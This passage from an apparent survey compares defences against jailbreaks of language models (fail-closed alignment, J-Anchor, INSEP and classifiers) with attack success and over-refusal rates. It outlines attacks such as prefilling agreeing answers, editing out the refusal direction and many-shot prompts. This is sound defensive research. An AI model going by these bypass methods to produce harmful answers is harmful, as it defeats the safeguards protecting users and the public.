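3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while the directions are missing, and to keep its original predictions on 4,700 harmless requests with nothing removed.

Each training round forces the model to learn a way of refusing that doesn't rely on the earlier ones. On Llama 3 8B, erasing all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The same erasure raised the rate to 97% in a comparison model where each training round had removed only the latest direction.

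After fail-closed alignment, the six attacks through the user's message succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across the five models, compared with 28.4% on the original models. The models answered about 80% of the XSTest requests, down from 92%. That is much better than the 59% after recovery training, but the comparison favours fail-closed alignment because its training data included 200 other XSTest requests. General accuracy fell by about half a point, and the average MT-Bench score fell from 6.6 to 6.3.

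The method was less consistent against prefills, which its training never included. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing answer, the method cut the attack's average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the five models fell to 5.5% or below, but Llama 3 8B stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%. The other four averaged about 6%.

Llama 3 8B was also the most resistant to attacks through the user's message, which succeeded only 0.5% of the time. It had many ways to refuse, but apparently all of them acted before or at the start of the answer. Having several refusal directions protects a model when an attack suppresses one of them, but it won't necessarily help once the answer has begun. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need explicit training against prefills.

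### Restoring refusal while the model writes

In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) measured how a model's internal signals of refusal and harmfulness change as it reads a prefill. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to write later. They measured refusal using words like "sorry" and "cannot", and harmfulness using words like "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weakened with each token of the prefill. By the end, the model still registered the harm but had lost its tendency to refuse. The refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal was still higher than is typical for them.

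J-Anchor, their November 2026 defence, restores that tendency without changing the model's parameters. It records both signals just before the answer starts, as numbers of standard deviations above the average for harmless text. It then sets a target for refusal:

target = ρ × the larger of the two recorded signals

The method splits the model's refusal signal into several components. During the prefill, whenever a component is below the target, the method adds enough to the activation to close the gap. Once the model is writing freely, the method adds to the activation only if the component is also below its original level. Suppose refusal starts at 2, harmfulness starts at 1.5, and ρ is 3. The target is 6, so if the prefill reduces refusal to 0.5, the method adds 5.5. Yang and colleagues call this restoration, but with ρ set to 2 or 3, the method pushes refusal well above its starting level.

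A check at the start leaves requests alone if neither signal is high enough. Removing this check cut Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 87% to 43%.

The table shows results for three small open-weight models, with reasoning turned off in any that had it. The attacks paired StrongREJECT requests with either a short fixed opening or the first 500 tokens of an answer.

| Model | Short prefill | 500-token prefill | XSTest requests refused |
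|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, still gave harmful answers 11.5% of the time after the long prefill. Over-refusal rose a little more on a second set of harmless requests, from 11.7% to 17.0% on Qwen3.5-4B. J-Anchor's main advantage is that it adds few refusals of harmless requests. *Any-Depth Alignment*, which checks for harm partway through an answer, blocked nearly as many attacks as J-Anchor, or more, but one version refused 60.4% of the XSTest requests on Gemma and 40.8% on Qwen3.5-4B.

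In a control experiment, the researchers pushed Gemma's activations in random directions instead of towards refusal, and the success rate of the short prefill still fell to 0.3%. The judge checked only whether the continuation was harmful, so pushing towards refusal may work on this model partly by disrupting the answer. Random directions were much less effective on the other three models.

J-Anchor needed no training on prefills, so its success doesn't depend on having seen similar ones. But it is software that runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run the model without it. J-Anchor is more useful to a provider that wants to keep accepting prefills through its API.

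### Hiding the refusal direction

Defences built into a model's parameters remain when someone downloads the model, but attackers can then edit those parameters. They usually estimate the refusal direction from average activations, as Arditi and colleagues did, then remove it permanently. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a model so that this estimate no longer captures much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

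They measure where each request falls along the estimated direction and calculate

separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, the separability is 8. If training brings the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, it falls to 0.08, and removing the direction then takes away little that the model needs for refusing. Each step trains on the harmful and harmless requests that are still easiest to tell apart. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests, so the model has to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in a way that the edit doesn't remove. A final term trains the model to refuse after it has begun to agree, as in Qi and colleagues' recovery examples.

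Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They attacked the models by editing the parameters in four ways and by prefilling. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP reduced the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.80 to 0.05 under the standard edit. Under Heretic, an automated tool that searches for the best edit, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.17. Over-refusal rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and general knowledge was unchanged.

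Under prefilling, the score fell from 0.101 to 0.022. The starting score was already low, probably because the openings were plain agreements, which Struppek and colleagues found to be among the weaker kinds of prefill. The drop is also weak evidence about the effect of hiding the refusal direction, since the recovery term targets prefills directly.

On the smallest Llama model, one rival to INSEP had a harm score of only 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests, so harm scores need to be read alongside over-refusal. When Brugere and colleagues averaged scores over the attacks, INSEP had the best combined score for safety, quality and knowledge on all eight models.

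The attackers in these tests could estimate a new direction from the defended model and choose the most effective layer to edit. Brugere and colleagues didn't test attacks that use optimization to find a better direction on the defended model, or attacks that fine-tune the model on harmful examples. They describe INSEP as making attacks harder, not impossible.

### Classifiers around the model

An input classifier checks a request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer. Prefills are hard for input classifiers to catch because the wording of the opening can make a harmful conversation look ordinary. Fang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal state of Llama 3 8B to sort inputs into harmful, harmless and uncertain. It recognized openly harmful requests well but often labelled prefills harmless, so they sent the inputs it passed to the recovery-trained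 copy. For uncertain inputs, they compared the two copies' predictions at each token and let the retrained copy take over when they disagreed strongly. The full system reduced the success rate of prefills to between 3.3% and 5.5%. The retrained copy alone did better against prefills, at 0.6%, but the full system was safer against several attacks through the user's message. The full system's MT-Bench score fell from 6.56 to 6.39, and its mathematics score barely changed. An output classifier should be less sensitive to how an answer started because it can check the harmful text itself, but a person running an open-weight model can leave out either classifier.

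### Results by type of attack

Few of these methods have been tested against a repetition attack. The defences against repetition come from separate work: holding a sink neuron at its normal level, filtering typed control tokens, and putting warnings around a many-shot prompt. The table gives a main result for each combination tested and leaves the other cells empty. The rates can't be used to rank the defences because each row comes from tests with different models, requests and judges.

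| Defence | Prefill | Other attacks through the prompt | Many-shot examples | One word repeated | Repeated control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting prefills at the API | Blocked on that API | | | | |
| Recovery examples, Llama 2 7B | 57.0% → 4.5% (40 tokens) | 36.5% → 18.4% (searched suffix) | | | |
| Consistency training, Llama 3.1 8B | Added compliance: 52 → 0 points | | | | |
| Fail-closed alignment, five models | 49.6% → 21.7% | 28.4% → 1.6% (six attacks) | | | |
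| J-Anchor, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% → 0.3% (500 tokens) | | | | |
| INSEP, Qwen2.5-7B | Harm score: 0.101 → 0.022 | | | | |
| Classifier with recovery-trained copy, Llama 3 8B | 68.5% → 4.5% (40 tokens) | 14.8% → 0.0% (five attacks) | | | |
| Warnings before and after the examples, Claude 2.0 | | | 61% → 2% | | |
| Sink-neuron repair | | | | Examples only, no rate | |
| Filtering typed control tokens | | | | | Blocks the tokens it covers |
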